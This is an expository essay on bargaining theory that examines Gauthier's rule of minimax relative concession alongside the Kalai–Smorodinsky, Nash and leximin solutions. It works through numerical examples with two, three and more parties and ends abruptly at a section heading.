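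Binmore calls Zeuthen's principle obsolete because it relies on an assumption about how bargainers behave that game theorists no longer need once they have specified the parties' possible moves. The comparison still counts against Gauthier, because Zeuthen's principle is also scale invariant and treats both parties alike, so these two features cannot be enough to establish minimax relative concession.

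### Claims that everyone can predict

In Gauthier's account, the opening claims help determine the final agreement. Binmore doubts that they could have this effect among fully informed people. Ann and Ben already know each other's options and preferences, so each can work out the other's claim in advance and learns nothing new when it is announced.

According to Binmore, if the parties then announced take-it-or-leave-it concessions at the same time, they would in effect be playing Nash's demand game, and their earlier claims would make no difference. He finds no other process in Gauthier's account that would connect the claims to the result.

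The rule's outcome depends strongly on the parties' claims. Suppose a new law forbids any outcome that gives Ann more than 70. Her claim falls from 100 to 70, and the rule now selects about (52.8, 37.7). Ann loses almost 9 units, although the original agreement is still legal and neither party expected her to get more than 70. In the demand game, the new law would give neither party a reason to change their demand, because 61.5 and 30.8 would remain best responses to each other.

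Gauthier could reply that claims matter because they determine how much each party is giving up, even if they convey no information. Accepting 61.5 was a large sacrifice for Ann when she could have had 100, and it is a smaller one now that she could have had only 70. This may be a good reason to think Ben is now entitled to more, but a self-interested Ann would still need a reason to give it to him.

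### A requirement of rationality or a norm of fairness

Matching concessions is most plausible when the parties' situations are exactly alike. If Ann and Ben had the same options and the same baseline, neither would have reason to expect the other to give up more. But the Nash solution and Gauthier's rule select the same outcome in such cases, so these cases can't show that rational people would prefer Gauthier's rule.

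Equally rational people can have unequal bargaining power when their situations differ. Uzan-Milofsky reports this objection from the philosophers Gilbert Harman and Robert Goodin. Goodin points out that a poor person may rationally settle for less because they have more to lose if the talks fail, while a richer person can hold out longer.

Suppose that, in Rubinstein's model, Ann and Ben are dividing $90 by alternating offers in quick succession. Their utility is linear in money, and Ann discounts future gains at twice Ben's rate. Ann gets about $30 and Ben about $60, whereas Gauthier's rule would give them $45 each. Ann bargains rationally in the model and gets less only because she is less patient.

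If Gauthier excluded impatience from his ideal bargain, as he excludes bluffing and differences in negotiating skill, he would need another reason for the parties to stop bargaining and agree. Binmore quotes the economist John Cross's remark that if it didn't matter when the parties agreed, it wouldn't matter whether they agreed at all.

Matching concessions also fits badly with how self-interested people respond to one another. Suppose Ann believes that Ben would accept 24, which is a relative concession of 52%. Under the premise, she must then be willing to concede up to 52% herself. A utility maximizer would instead demand 70. Gauthier would say that Ann can't expect someone as rational as she is to concede so much. That is true if rationality requires equal relative concessions, but this is what he set out to show.

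Uzan-Milofsky concludes that Gauthier's bargainers are constrained maximizers before they have agreed on anything, putting mutual advantage ahead of individual gain. Harman (1988) similarly interprets Gauthier as holding that certain principles of impartiality come before any actual agreement. If they are right, Gauthier has built into the bargaining some of the morality he hoped to derive from it.

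Harman's discussion, as Uzan-Milofsky reports it, also suggests a defence of the rule that does not rely on fairness. When many outcomes are possible, people may settle on one because it stands out, and the outcome with equal relative concessions might stand out in this way. But what stands out depends on psychology and may differ from person to person. An equal split of the money, or the outcome with the largest total, could stand out just as much.

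Matching concessions is therefore better understood as a norm of fairness than as a requirement of rationality. Under this norm, people should not expect others to give up a larger share of their possible gain than they would give up themselves. Rational people can follow the norm, since the outcome it supports is an equilibrium of the demand game, but they can also reject it without an error of reasoning. Gauthier acknowledged in 1988 that he would have to abandon much of his core argument if his appeal to equal rationality turned out to be a moral appeal in disguise, and by 1993 he had stopped appealing to equal rationality.

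The derivation still works for people who accept the norm for moral reasons. If Ann and Ben both think it unfair to ask for a larger relative concession than they would make themselves, and both want an agreement, they have good reason to choose (61.5, 30.8). But Gauthier also wanted to persuade the sceptic who takes the largest piece of cake and sees no reason to be fair, and that person has no reason to accept the norm.

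## The match with the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for two parties

Eleven years before *Morals by Agreement*, Kalai and Smorodinsky derived the same division from axioms in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem* (1975). They kept Nash's axioms of Pareto optimality, symmetry and scale invariance but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. They proved that only one solution for two parties meets all four conditions. Their proof does not use concessions, so it might support Gauthier's rule even for someone who rejects his premise of matching concessions.

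### The theorem and its proof

Monotonicity limits how the outcome may change when the options improve. Suppose the baseline and the ideal point stay the same but, whatever party 1 demands, party 2 can now get at least as much as before. Monotonicity requires that party 2 not end up with less, and the same goes for party 1 when the roles are reversed. (Kalai and Smorodinsky's own version is slightly stronger, because it also covers cases in which party 2's best payoff rises, but the proof works without this.)

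The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the best feasible outcome at which both parties have the same relative benefit. On a graph, it is the point where the line from the baseline to the ideal point crosses the frontier.

The proof starts by rescaling, as Nash's did. Scale invariance lets us choose units in which the baseline is (0, 0) and the ideal point is (1, 1). A party's relative benefit is then their payoff, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the highest feasible point on the diagonal, which we can call (a, a). Theorists usually assume that a party can take less than an agreement offers, so (1, 0) and (0, 1) are also feasible.

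Let T be the set with corners (0, 0), (1, 0), (a, a) and (0, 1). T lies inside the original set S because S is convex and contains all four corners. T is symmetric, and (a, a) is its only Pareto-optimal point with equal payoffs, so any solution that satisfies symmetry and Pareto optimality must select (a, a) from T.

S contains T and has the same baseline and ideal point. Whatever party 1 demands, party 2 can get at least as much in S as in T, so by monotonicity party 2 must get at least a in S. By the same reasoning, party 1 must get at least a. No other outcome in S gives both parties at least a, so the solution to the original problem is (a, a).

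There is no other such outcome. If a feasible outcome gave party 2 exactly a and party 1 more than a, the parties could combine it with a small chance of (0, 1). This would raise party 2's payoff above a and still leave party 1 with more than a, so a higher point on the diagonal would be feasible after all.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies monotonicity. If the baseline and the ideal point stay fixed, so does the line between them, and better options can only move the crossing point further out along that line.

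Dividing Ann's payoffs by 100 and Ben's by 50 gives a frontier through (0, 1), (0.5, 0.8) and (1, 0), and a is about 0.615. The set T leaves out the corner at (0.5, 0.8), which is the Nash solution. Putting the corner back gives both Ann and Ben better options, so monotonicity requires that neither lose, and from (0.615, 0.615) neither can gain unless the other loses.

Gauthier's rule selects the same point because (a, a) is Pareto optimal and both parties make the same relative concession there. Binmore therefore treats the rule as equivalent to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution for two parties. Chen and Hooker note in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) that people sometimes describe the solution as minimizing each player's relative concession. The match depends on lotteries, and it can fail with more than two parties.

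### What monotonicity rules out

Kalai and Smorodinsky's complaint about the Nash solution, as Kapeller and Steinerberger (2017), in *Stability, Fairness and Random Walks in the Bargaining Problem*, explain it, was that a party can lose when the set of options grows. Suppose the baseline is (0, 0) and the frontier changes as follows:

| Frontier | Nash solution | Kalai–Smorodinsky solution |
|---|---|---|
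| Before: (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75), (1, 0) | (0.75, 0.75) | (0.75, 0.75) |
| After: (0, 1), (1, 0.7), (1, 0) | (1, 0.7) | (0.77, 0.77) |

After the change, party 2 has at least as much available as before, whatever party 1 demands. If party 1 demands 0.75, party 2 can get 0.775 instead of 0.75, and if party 1 demands 1, party 2 can get 0.7 instead of nothing. The ideal point is (1, 1) before and after the change. Yet party 2's payoff under the Nash solution falls from 0.75 to 0.7, which violates monotonicity. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, it rises from 0.75 to about 0.77.

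The Nash solution moves because party 1's payoff can now rise by a third while party 2's falls by only about 7%, which increases the product of their gains from 0.56 to 0.70. From (1, 0.7), raising party 2's payoff to 0.77 would reduce party 1's by almost a quarter. Someone who thinks an agreement should depend on how much one party must give up to help the other may therefore prefer the Nash solution here.

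Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, calculates that the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can be at most √5/6, or about 0.37, apart when each party's payoffs run from 0 to 1. This maximum occurs when the frontier runs through (0, 1), (0.5, 1) and (1, 0), where the Nash solution is (0.5, 1) and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is about (0.67, 0.67). Party 2 can then have its full claim while party 1 still gets half. Steinerberger thinks the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives no weight to this advantage and the Nash solution perhaps gives it too much. For Ann and Ben, the distance is about 0.22.

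### Axioms and an account of bargaining

The theorem and Gauthier's argument lead to the same outcome, but the theorem does not confirm the argument. Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms concern how a solution should behave across different problems, while Gauthier's premises concern what people claim and concede in a single negotiation. An arbitrator could apply the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to people who refuse to match anyone's concessions, so the theorem does not show that rational bargainers would match them. Gauthier's premises do imply a monotonic outcome, but that gives someone who doubts the premises no reason to accept monotonicity.

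Kalai and Smorodinsky present their axioms as describing how the players behave. Binmore replies that they have only axioms and no model of bargaining that would produce such behaviour. Chen and Hooker also distinguish the axiomatic argument from a possible bargaining argument, in which each party rationally tries to minimize their own relative concession over repeated rounds.

Chen and Hooker also question the axioms because scale invariance arguably rules out the comparisons between people that we need to judge fairness. In the first step of the proof, we rescale Ann's and Ben's payoffs so that T looks the same from both sides. Symmetry then gives them the same share of what each could have gained, even if the loss matters much more to one than to the other.

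### Monotonicity against independence

Binmore rejects the usual reason for accepting monotonicity, which is that a party with better options has a stronger bargaining position. He calls this claim "certainly false as a general proposition". His counterexamples are Nash's demand game and Rubinstein's model of alternating offers, both of which can lead to the Nash solution.

Rubinstein's model shows how party 2 can lose in the example above. Suppose each round of delay reduces both payoffs by 1%, and both parties expect to settle at (0.769, 0.769) on the new frontier. Party 1 can refuse and offer party 2 slightly more than 0.7615. Party 2 will accept, because 0.769 after another round of delay is worth only 0.7615. Party 1 then gets about 0.795, worth 0.787 after the delay, which is still more than 0.769. If party 2 tries the same tactic, it ends up with only 0.764. Party 1 can therefore keep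 pushing until the agreement is at (1, 0.7). In this procedure, the improvement in party 2's options matters less than party 1's new ability to gain a lot by taking a little from party 2.

Binmore defends independence of irrelevant alternatives in a similar way, as a property of certain games. In these games, each pair of strategies leads to a particular outcome, or to the baseline if that outcome is not feasible. Suppose some options are removed but the equilibrium outcome remains. A party that could not gain by changing strategy before still cannot, because the change leads either to the same payoff as before or to the baseline. The original strategies are still an equilibrium, so the outcome does not change. Binmore assumes that the game has only one non-trivial equilibrium, and he admits that a careful argument would require more discussion of this.

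These arguments concern what bargainers will do, but people choosing a rule in advance might want monotonicity for a different reason. Under the Nash solution, party 2 would gain by obstructing the change in the example, although the change could benefit everyone. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also creates this problem when the ideal point moves. For example, the law that limits Ann to 70 raises Ben's payoff to 37.7, so he has a reason to oppose its repeal. Under the Nash solution he would get 40 with or without the law. Each solution therefore sometimes gives someone a reason to resist new options, and monotonicity removes this reason only when the ideal point stays the same.

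The two solutions also have more in common than the dispute suggests. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, points out that both satisfy a weak form of independence, which can replace monotonicity in deriving the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution when the parties cannot use lotteries. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies some such condition because, if the parties lose some options but keep the baseline, the ideal point and the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome, the line from the baseline to the ideal point still meets the frontier at the same place.

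Other derivations avoid Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity axiom even when lotteries are available. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* (2011) combines a restricted form of independence with the condition that a party should not lose when their own baseline payoff improves. A critic who rejects that axiom therefore has to answer these derivations separately.

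Kapeller and Steinerberger offer a different kind of support. They imagine a divorcing couple who have agreed on a method of dividing their property but can first ask a court to assign a disputed vase at random. Each decision shifts the baseline slightly in a random direction. In one example with a shift of 0.01, party 2 expects to gain about 0.0017 by going to court under the Nash solution, but only about 0.000006 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Kapeller and Steinerberger prove that only one scale-invariant division entirely removes the incentive to go to court. That division is sometimes wasteful, so they use it as a minimum that a reasonable solution should improve on for both parties. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution seems always to do so.

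Peitler rejects both solutions because neither treats the group as a rational decision-maker. Suppose an arbitrator must give an indivisible object to one of two people. Both solutions recommend a coin toss and don't allow the arbitrator to choose either person outright. But an arbitrator who maximizes expected utility values the toss at the average of the two outcomes, so the toss cannot be better than both. Peitler would instead maximize the sum of the parties' relative benefits, which for Ann and Ben gives (50, 40). Gauthier can reply to this objection because he denies that a bargain between separate people is one person's choice. If Ann and Ben each want a fair chance at the object, both can rationally prefer the coin toss.

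### Moulin's game

Binmore accepts that better options do strengthen a bargainer in some games. His example is the game that Moulin constructed in *Implementing the Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solution* (1984). Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn (2014), in *Revising Claims and Resisting Ultimatums in Bargaining Problems*, describe it as an auction for the right to make the first proposal. With Ann and Ben as the players, it works as follows:

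1. Ann and Ben simultaneously name a probability of breakdown. Whoever names the lower probability becomes the leader.
2. The leader proposes an outcome.
3. The other player accepts it or insists on their own full claim. If they insist, the talks break down with the probability that the leader named, and both get the baseline. Otherwise they get their full claim.

(In Binmore's summary, the lottery also applies to the leader's proposal. But the leader would then have to offer the other player everything, so the game would not lead to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution.)

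Suppose Ann leads after naming 50%. Ben can refuse her proposal and have an even chance of getting 50, which is worth 25 to him. Ann therefore has to offer him 25 and keeps about 68.8. Ben would have done better to name 49% and lead himself. He would have had to offer Ann 51, but would have kept 39.2.

Ann and Ben have a reason to undercut each other until both name a probability of about 38.5%. At that point, the leader has to offer the other player 61.5% of their claim and can keep 61.5% of their own, so leading is no longer an advantage. Naming a lower probability would be a mistake. If Ann named 30%, she would have to offer Ben 35 and keep only 56.3.

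The result is (61.5, 30.8), and the probability that Ann and Ben name equals their relative concession. By naming 38.5%, each can guarantee at least 61.5% of their claim, because they can keep that share if they lead, and refusing is worth at least as much if the other leads with a lower number.

Moulin's game therefore has a process that makes the final agreement depend on the opening claims. Binmore could not find such a process in Gauthier's account. Ann's claim matters because she can pursue it if she refuses Ben's proposal. If a law limits her to 70, refusing is worth less to her, so Ben can offer her less.

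Binmore complains that the game's rules are unnatural. He asks who organized the game, where the referee came from and what makes the players obey. If Ben refuses Ann's proposal and the lottery ends in breakdown, both would gain by ignoring the result and talking again. The rules also require Ann to accept a 38.5% risk of breakdown even if Ben offers to take 49 instead of his full claim of 50, although she would do better to agree at once. Binmore prefers models with as few unexplained constraints as possible. He argues that Rubinstein's model with very rapid offers gives the players no obvious reason to cheat.

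This complaint is especially awkward for Gauthier because he rules out threats that would be irrational to carry out. The risk of breakdown in Moulin's game is such a threat whenever the other player asks for less than everything. A referee could enforce it, but Gauthier's contractors choose their principles before any institutions exist.

Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, report that other theorists have extended Moulin's method from the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to the Nash solution and to the maximization of total relative benefit. In these games, each player bids by proposing an outcome and promising certain payoffs to everyone, and the player whose promises score highest on the chosen standard wins. A theorist can get a different solution by changing how the auction ranks the bids, so the existence of a suitable game is weak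 evidence that rational people would choose its outcome.

Goel and Krishnaswamy add that Moulin's approach assumes each player's best outcome leaves everyone else at the baseline. Ann and Ben's problem meets this condition, but the frontier through (1, 0.7) does not, because party 1 can get its full claim while party 2 gets 0.7.

### When bargainers can revise their claims

Moulin assumed that a player who refuses will insist on their full claim. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn add an earlier stage in which the players choose and announce their claims. The rest of the game follows Moulin's, except that a separate rule determines how far the leader can retreat from the opening claims when proposing a compromise.

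If the players cannot revise their claims, the outcome is the Nash solution. Suppose Ann claims 61.5 and Ben claims 40. By Zeuthen's measure, Ann would accept up to a 19% risk of breakdown and Ben up to 23%. If Ben names 21%, Ann cannot win. She will not take a 21% risk to pursue her own claim, and if she undercuts him to lead, he will refuse her proposal. Ann therefore does better to start with a smaller claim, and her best protection is to claim 50, her payoff at the Nash solution.

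If the players can revise their claims freely, a large opening claim no longer prevents a compromise, and it gives the player more to fall back on. Ann then claims 100, Ben claims 50, and they agree on (61.5, 30.8). This supports Gauthier's premise of maximal claims, since the players choose such claims out of self-interest. It also explains why the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions can both seem like natural results of claims and concessions. When the players can revise their claims only partly, they usually claim less than the maximum and make concessions in proportion to these smaller claims.

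The players do not control how far they can revise their claims. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn suggest that limits could come from a negotiator's instructions, losses from changing plans, or an aversion to conceding. Gauthier's ideal bargainers seem to face none of these limits, so free revision is arguably the right case for them. But the game still requires the leader to stick to an announced risk of breakdown. Spinnewijn and Spinnewyn defend this by noting that people reject unfair ultimatums even when doing so leaves them worse off. This makes the commitment believable for people who resent unfairness, but Gauthier's bargainers are supposed to care only about their own gains.

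### Between equal gains and equal losses

*Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution* (Rachmilevitch 2011) gives the most direct support for the rule as a standard of fairness. Rachmilevitch starts from two common ideas about fairness, that I should gain as much as you gain and that you should sacrifice as much as I sacrifice. He defines a solution as guaranteeing minimal equity if each party always gets at least the smaller of the payoffs that these two standards would give them. He proves that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-invariant solution for two parties that guarantees minimal equity.

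To see that the solution has this property, suppose Ann has more to gain than Ben. With equal proportions, she gets more than she would with equal gains. She also gives up more units than Ben, so a move to equal losses would help her and hurt him. Ben therefore gets at least as much as he would with equal losses.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is the only scale-invariant solution that satisfies minimal equity. If we rescale the utilities so that both parties have the same amount to gain, the equal-gains, equal-losses and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions all select the same point. Minimal equity requires that each party get at least their payoff at that point, and because the point is Pareto optimal, no other feasible point meets this requirement. By scale invariance, the solution must also match Kalai–Smorodinsky in the original units.

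Rachmilevitch's theorem strengthens Gauthier's defence of the division between Adelaide and Ernest as a compromise between equal gains and equal losses. Many divisions lie between those two, but only equal proportions guarantee each party at least the smaller of the payoffs they would get from equal gains and from equal losses, however we measure their utilities.

The argument depends heavily on this last condition. In Ann and Ben's original units, minimal equity requires only 41.7 for Ann and 22.2 for Ben, and the Nash solution gives both of them more. The Nash solution fails the requirement only after we double Ben's numbers, when both standards would give Ann 61.5 and she gets 50. Someone who thinks the original units are the right ones for comparing Ann with Ben has no reason to worry about this failure, and someone who thinks no units are right for this might ask why equal gains or equal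 losses should matter at all.

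## Three or more parties

With two parties and lotteries, minimax relative concession always selects the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. With three parties, one may still be able to gain after the other two have reached their limit, and the two standards can then select different outcomes.

### How equal shares can waste a gain

Suppose Ann wants a hall for a concert, Ben wants it for a play on the same evening, and Cleo runs the bar and does equally well from either event. The hall stays shut unless all three agree. With payoffs in the order Ann, Ben, Cleo, the baseline is (0, 0, 0), the concert gives (1, 0, 1) and the play gives (0, 1, 1). They can also agree to a lottery over these outcomes. The most each can get is 1, so the ideal point is (1, 1, 1) and each person's relative benefit equals their payoff.

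Minimax relative concession selects a coin toss between the concert and the play, which gives (½, ½, 1). Any other lottery leaves Ann or Ben with less than ½. Ann and Ben each concede 50%, and Cleo concedes nothing.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution requires equal relative benefits. But under any lottery Cleo's payoff is the sum of Ann's and Ben's, so all three payoffs can be equal only at 0, and the hall stays shut. If Cleo can throw away some of her gains, perhaps by closing the bar early, the solution improves to (½, ½, ½). This is still wasteful, because Cleo could have had another ½ without making Ann or Ben worse off.

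Once Cleo can throw gains away, Gauthier's rule as he states it permits this waste too, because the largest relative concession is 50% at (½, ½, ½), at (½, ½, 1) and at every point between them. His premises are stricter than his rule, because he assumes that nobody will concede more than is needed for agreement, and Cleo doesn't need to concede anything.

An obvious repair is to apply the rule only to Pareto-optimal outcomes. *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (Binois, Picheny and colleagues, 2019) does this when tuning machine-learning systems. With three parties and lotteries, this always leaves exactly one outcome. Suppose there were two, and in both the smallest benefit was v, the highest it can be. The smallest benefit from an even lottery between them would also be v. At least two parties must get v from this lottery, because if only one did,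 adding a small chance of that party's favourite outcome would raise the smallest benefit. Those two parties must also get v from both original outcomes. The outcomes therefore differ only for the third party, so the one that is worse for that party is not Pareto optimal.

With four parties, the repair can allow many outcomes. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 to divide, while Cleo and Dan have $150 to divide but neither can use more than $100. Nobody gets anything unless all four agree. Ann and Ben must get $50 each, since otherwise one of them would concede more than 50%. Cleo and Dan can then divide their $150 in any way that gives each at least $50, and the largest concession stays at 50%.

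### Leximin

The lexicographic maximin solution, or leximin, settles such cases by first making the smallest relative benefit as large as possible. Among the outcomes that achieve this, it makes the second smallest as large as possible, and so on. In the four-party example, it gives Cleo and Dan $75 each.

If the parties can throw gains away, the leximin outcome can be found in stages. Everyone's relative benefit rises from the baseline at the same rate until someone can gain no more. Those who have reached their limit keep their payoffs, and the process continues with the rest. In the hall, all three rise together to ½, where Ann and Ben stop, and Cleo continues to 1. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution stops at the end of the first stage.

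Leximin is a natural extension of Gauthier's reasoning, but his premises do not quite imply it. Since Ann and Ben each concede 50%, the premise of matching concessions implies that Cleo should be willing to concede 50% as well, even if Dan then concedes nothing. To reach $75 each, Gauthier would have to apply the premise again to Cleo and Dan alone, the only people who still have something to bargain over.

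Goel and Krishnaswamy designed a game that leads self-interested players to the leximin outcome through a series of choices between two proposals. But like Moulin's game, it does not cover cases such as the hall, where Cleo's best outcomes always give something to Ann or Ben.

### Why the two-party theorem does not extend

Kalai and Smorodinsky's axioms conflict when there are three or more parties. In *An Impossibility Result Concerning n-Person Bargaining Games* (1979), the economist Roth proved that no solution can then satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry and restricted monotonicity together. Restricted monotonicity requires that nobody lose when new options appear but the baseline and the ideal point stay the same. Roth's proof does not use scale invariance, so allowing comparisons between people's utilities would not remove the conflict.

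The hall example shows how the proof works. Initially, every Pareto-optimal outcome gives Cleo 1. Suppose the parties then discover that they could hold both events by using the bar's space, which would give (1, 1, 0). The ideal point is still (1, 1, 1), but each of the three plans now leaves out one person, so the problem is symmetric. Symmetry and Pareto optimality therefore require (⅔, ⅔, ⅔). Cleo loses a third of her payoff because the group has more options, which restricted monotonicity forbids.

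The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution satisfies restricted monotonicity but is not Pareto optimal, while leximin is Pareto optimal but violates restricted monotonicity. This weakens the argument from monotonicity for preferring Gauthier's rule to the Nash solution. Cleo has a reason to keep quiet about the new plan under both leximin and the Nash solution, since both move from (½, ½, 1) to (⅔, ⅔, ⅔).

Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, found a set of axioms that avoids the conflict. He proved that leximin, applied to relative benefits, is the only solution with these five properties:

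1. Pareto optimality.
2. Symmetry, which here means that the parties' names make no difference.
3. Scale invariance.
4. Individual monotonicity: if the options improve but the combinations of payoffs open to everyone except party i stay the same, party i does not lose.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives other than the ideal point: if the parties lose some options but keep the baseline, the ideal point and the selected outcome, the selection does not change.

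The fourth condition does not protect Cleo from the new plan, because the plan changes what the others can have. Ann and Ben can now both get 1, which was impossible before. The fifth condition is a weaker version of the Nash axiom that Gauthier rejected. His objection does not apply to it, because it covers only cases where everyone's best prospects stay the same.

Chen (2000), in *Individual monotonicity and the leximin solution*, later derived leximin differently, by applying individual monotonicity to every feasible outcome, including those that leave someone below the baseline. This makes the axiom much stronger, but it is hard to see why Gauthier's contractors would accept it in this form. They would never agree to outcomes that leave someone below the baseline, so they would need some other reason to let those outcomes influence the result.

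### When one party takes their share and leaves

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cleo have $100 to divide, and Cleo can use at most $50. Their claims are $100, $100 and $50, so the rule gives each person 40% of their claim, which is $40 for Ann, $40 for Ben and $20 for Cleo. Ann takes her $40 and leaves. If Ben and Cleo now apply the rule to the remaining $60, Ben can claim $60 and Cleo can still claim $50, so Ben gets $32.73 and Cleo $27.27. Cleo therefore has a reason to reopen the agreement, although Ann took only what they had all agreed on.

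The Nash solution does not have this problem. It gives each of them a third of the $100, and Ben and Cleo would divide the remaining two thirds equally.

*Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (Driesen 2016) offers a defence that would apply here. If best prospects matter in bargaining, the second negotiation is a poor test of the first, because Ben's best prospect has fallen by 40% and Cleo's has not fallen at all. Driesen therefore requires an agreement to survive renegotiation by two parties only when their best prospects have changed in the same proportion, and leximin meets this requirement. The defence assumes that Ben's share should depend on money he could have received only if Ann had received nothing. Anyone who doubts this assumption will see the example as a further reason to doubt the rule.

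Driesen also drops the symmetry requirement. His remaining axioms allow weighted versions of leximin, in which some parties' relative benefits rise faster than others'. Gauthier needs equal weights, which he tries to justify by appealing to the parties' equal rationality.

### Fairness between equal gains and equal losses

For two parties, Kalai–Smorodinsky is the only scale-invariant solution that satisfies minimal equity, which means it guarantees everyone at least the smaller of their equal-gains and equal-losses payoffs. Rachmilevitch states that no scale-invariant solution satisfies minimal equity for three or more parties. He argues that such a solution would have to match Kalai–Smorodinsky, which sometimes violates minimal equity, but he omits the example that would show the violation.

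This negative result appears to be mistaken, because on his definitions no such example can exist. Measure payoffs from a baseline of 0. Suppose that equal gains give everyone t and that equal losses take l from each party's ideal payoff mᵢ. A lottery with probability l/(t + l) of the first outcome and t/(t + l) of the second gives party i

t·mᵢ/(t + l).

Everyone then receives the same fraction of their ideal payoff, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them at least this much. If mᵢ is at least t + l, party i gets at least t, the equal-gains payoff. If mᵢ is smaller, party i gets at least mᵢ − l, the equal-losses payoff. The argument works for any number of parties.

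Uniqueness, however, fails with more than two parties. In the hall, if Cleo can throw gains away, equal gains and equal losses both give everyone ½. Minimal equity therefore accepts both the wasteful (½, ½, ½) and the leximin outcome (½, ½, 1). The standard of equal losses can also fail by leaving someone below the baseline. If Cleo could use only $20 of the $100, equal losses would cost each person $40, which is $20 more than she could gain.

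### What some of the parties could do without the rest

So far, the parties have had to agree unanimously or get nothing. With three or more parties, some can often cooperate without the others. Roth notes that most two-player cooperative games can be treated as bargaining problems, but that with more players bargaining problems are only a special case. A bargaining problem leaves out what a coalition of only some of the parties could achieve on its own.

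Suppose Ann and Ben can make $90 together, or $100 if Cleo joins them. Nobody makes anything alone, and Cleo makes nothing with only one of the others. If each can claim the whole $100, the rule gives everyone $33.33. Ann and Ben would then have $66.67 between them, so they would do better to leave Cleo out.

Gauthier's limit on claims, which bars anyone from claiming surplus from cooperation in which they take no part, is meant to prevent this. The limit hardly matters with two parties, since neither can produce any surplus without the other, but with three its effect depends on how it is read. Cleo takes part in the venture that makes $100, so on a literal reading she could still claim all of it. The limit helps only if it caps her claim at the $10 her participation adds. Ann and Ben could each still claim $100, since nobody makes anything unless both take part.

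For comparison, the Shapley value, a standard method for dividing a coalition's gains, gives each party the average of what it adds over all the orders in which the parties could join one at a time. Cleo adds $10 if she joins last and nothing otherwise. She joins last in two of the six orders, so she gets $3.33.

| Method | Ann | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule, with claims of $100 each | $33.33 | $33.33 | $33.33 |
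| The rule, with Cleo's claim limited to $10 | $47.62 | $47.62 | $4.76 |
| Shapley value | $48.33 | $48.33 | $3.33 |

The limit brings the rule close to the Shapley value, and applying the rule in stages, as Gauthier suggested for related cases, produces that value exactly. Ann and Ben first divide their $90 equally. All three then divide the extra $10 equally, which leaves Ann and Ben with $48.33 each and Cleo with $3.33. *Single NTU-value solutions* (Calvo 2004) describes a bargaining model that takes coalitions into account from the start. The model leads to the Shapley value when the parties can transfer payoffs freely, and variations of it extend the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Gauthier's approach can therefore accommodate coalitions, but his rule does not itself take them into account.

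Limiting claims to what each person adds is not enough in larger groups. Suppose that raising the total from $90 to $100 takes three helpers, and that the extra $10 disappears if any of them leaves. Each helper can then claim the same $10. With claims of $100, $100, $10, $10 and $10, the rule gives the helpers about $13 in total, which is more than the $10 they add as a group. Ann and Ben get about $87, less than the $90 they could make without the helpers. Applying the rule in stages avoids this, because all five would share only the extra $10.

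Stages do not help when coalitions compete for the same members. Suppose any two of Ann, Ben and Cleo can make $90, and all three can make $100. Each person adds only $10 to what the other two could make, so the limited claims total $30 and leave $70 that nobody may claim. The Shapley value and the rule without the limit both select an equal split, but any two people could then leave and make $90 together instead of $66.67. Any other division gives some pair even less than $66.67, so that pair also has a reason to leave.

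Gauthier could reply that his contractors are choosing principles for a whole society, and the alternative is general egoism rather than a smaller society. But if two people can gain by cooperating under their own rules, they have no self-interested reason to ignore that option. His premise that some outcome is acceptable to every rational party is then hard to defend, because under any agreement among the three, two of them could do better by cooperating without the third.

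## Whether contractors would settle on this rule rather than another

With only two parties, nobody can leave to join a rival coalition, but the parties can still disagree about which rule to use. Ann and Ben's baseline is (0, 0), and their frontier runs through (0, 50), (50, 40) and (100, 0). Four familiar rules select efficient outcomes for them:

| Rule | Ann gets | Ben gets | Ann's ranking | Ben's ranking |
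|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal absolute concessions | 72.2 | 22.2 | 1st | 4th |
| Minimax relative concession | 61.5 | 30.8 | 2nd | 3rd |
| Nash solution | 50 | 40 | 3rd | 2nd |
| Equal gains | 41.7 | 41.7 | 4th | 1st |

Because all four outcomes are Pareto optimal, any switch between them that helps Ann or Ben hurts the other, so their rankings are exact opposites. If they already know which bargaining problem they face, choosing a rule is just the same problem with fewer options.

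Accepting an outcome is also different from accepting the rule that selects it. Ann might accept (61.5, 30.8) because she doubts that Ben will offer more, without committing to anything in future. If she accepts the rule, she must be willing to follow it in other cases, including those where another rule would give her more. Gauthier needs his contractors to accept the rule, since they are choosing principles for a whole society.

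People might find it easier to agree on a rule before they know which side of a bargain they will be on. Suppose Ann and Ben expect to face this problem many times, each in Ann's position half the time. If payoffs in both positions are on the same scale, each expects an average of 46.2 from Gauthier's rule, 45 from the Nash solution and 47.2 from equal absolute concessions. They now rank these rules the same way, but both would do better still by maximizing the sum of payoffs, which gives an average of 50. If payoffs in Ben's position are worth twice as much, the Nash solution gives the largest sum, with an average of 65 compared with 61.5 under Gauthier's rule. In both cases, self-interest leads them to agree on a rule other than Gauthier's.

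### Bargaining over the rule itself

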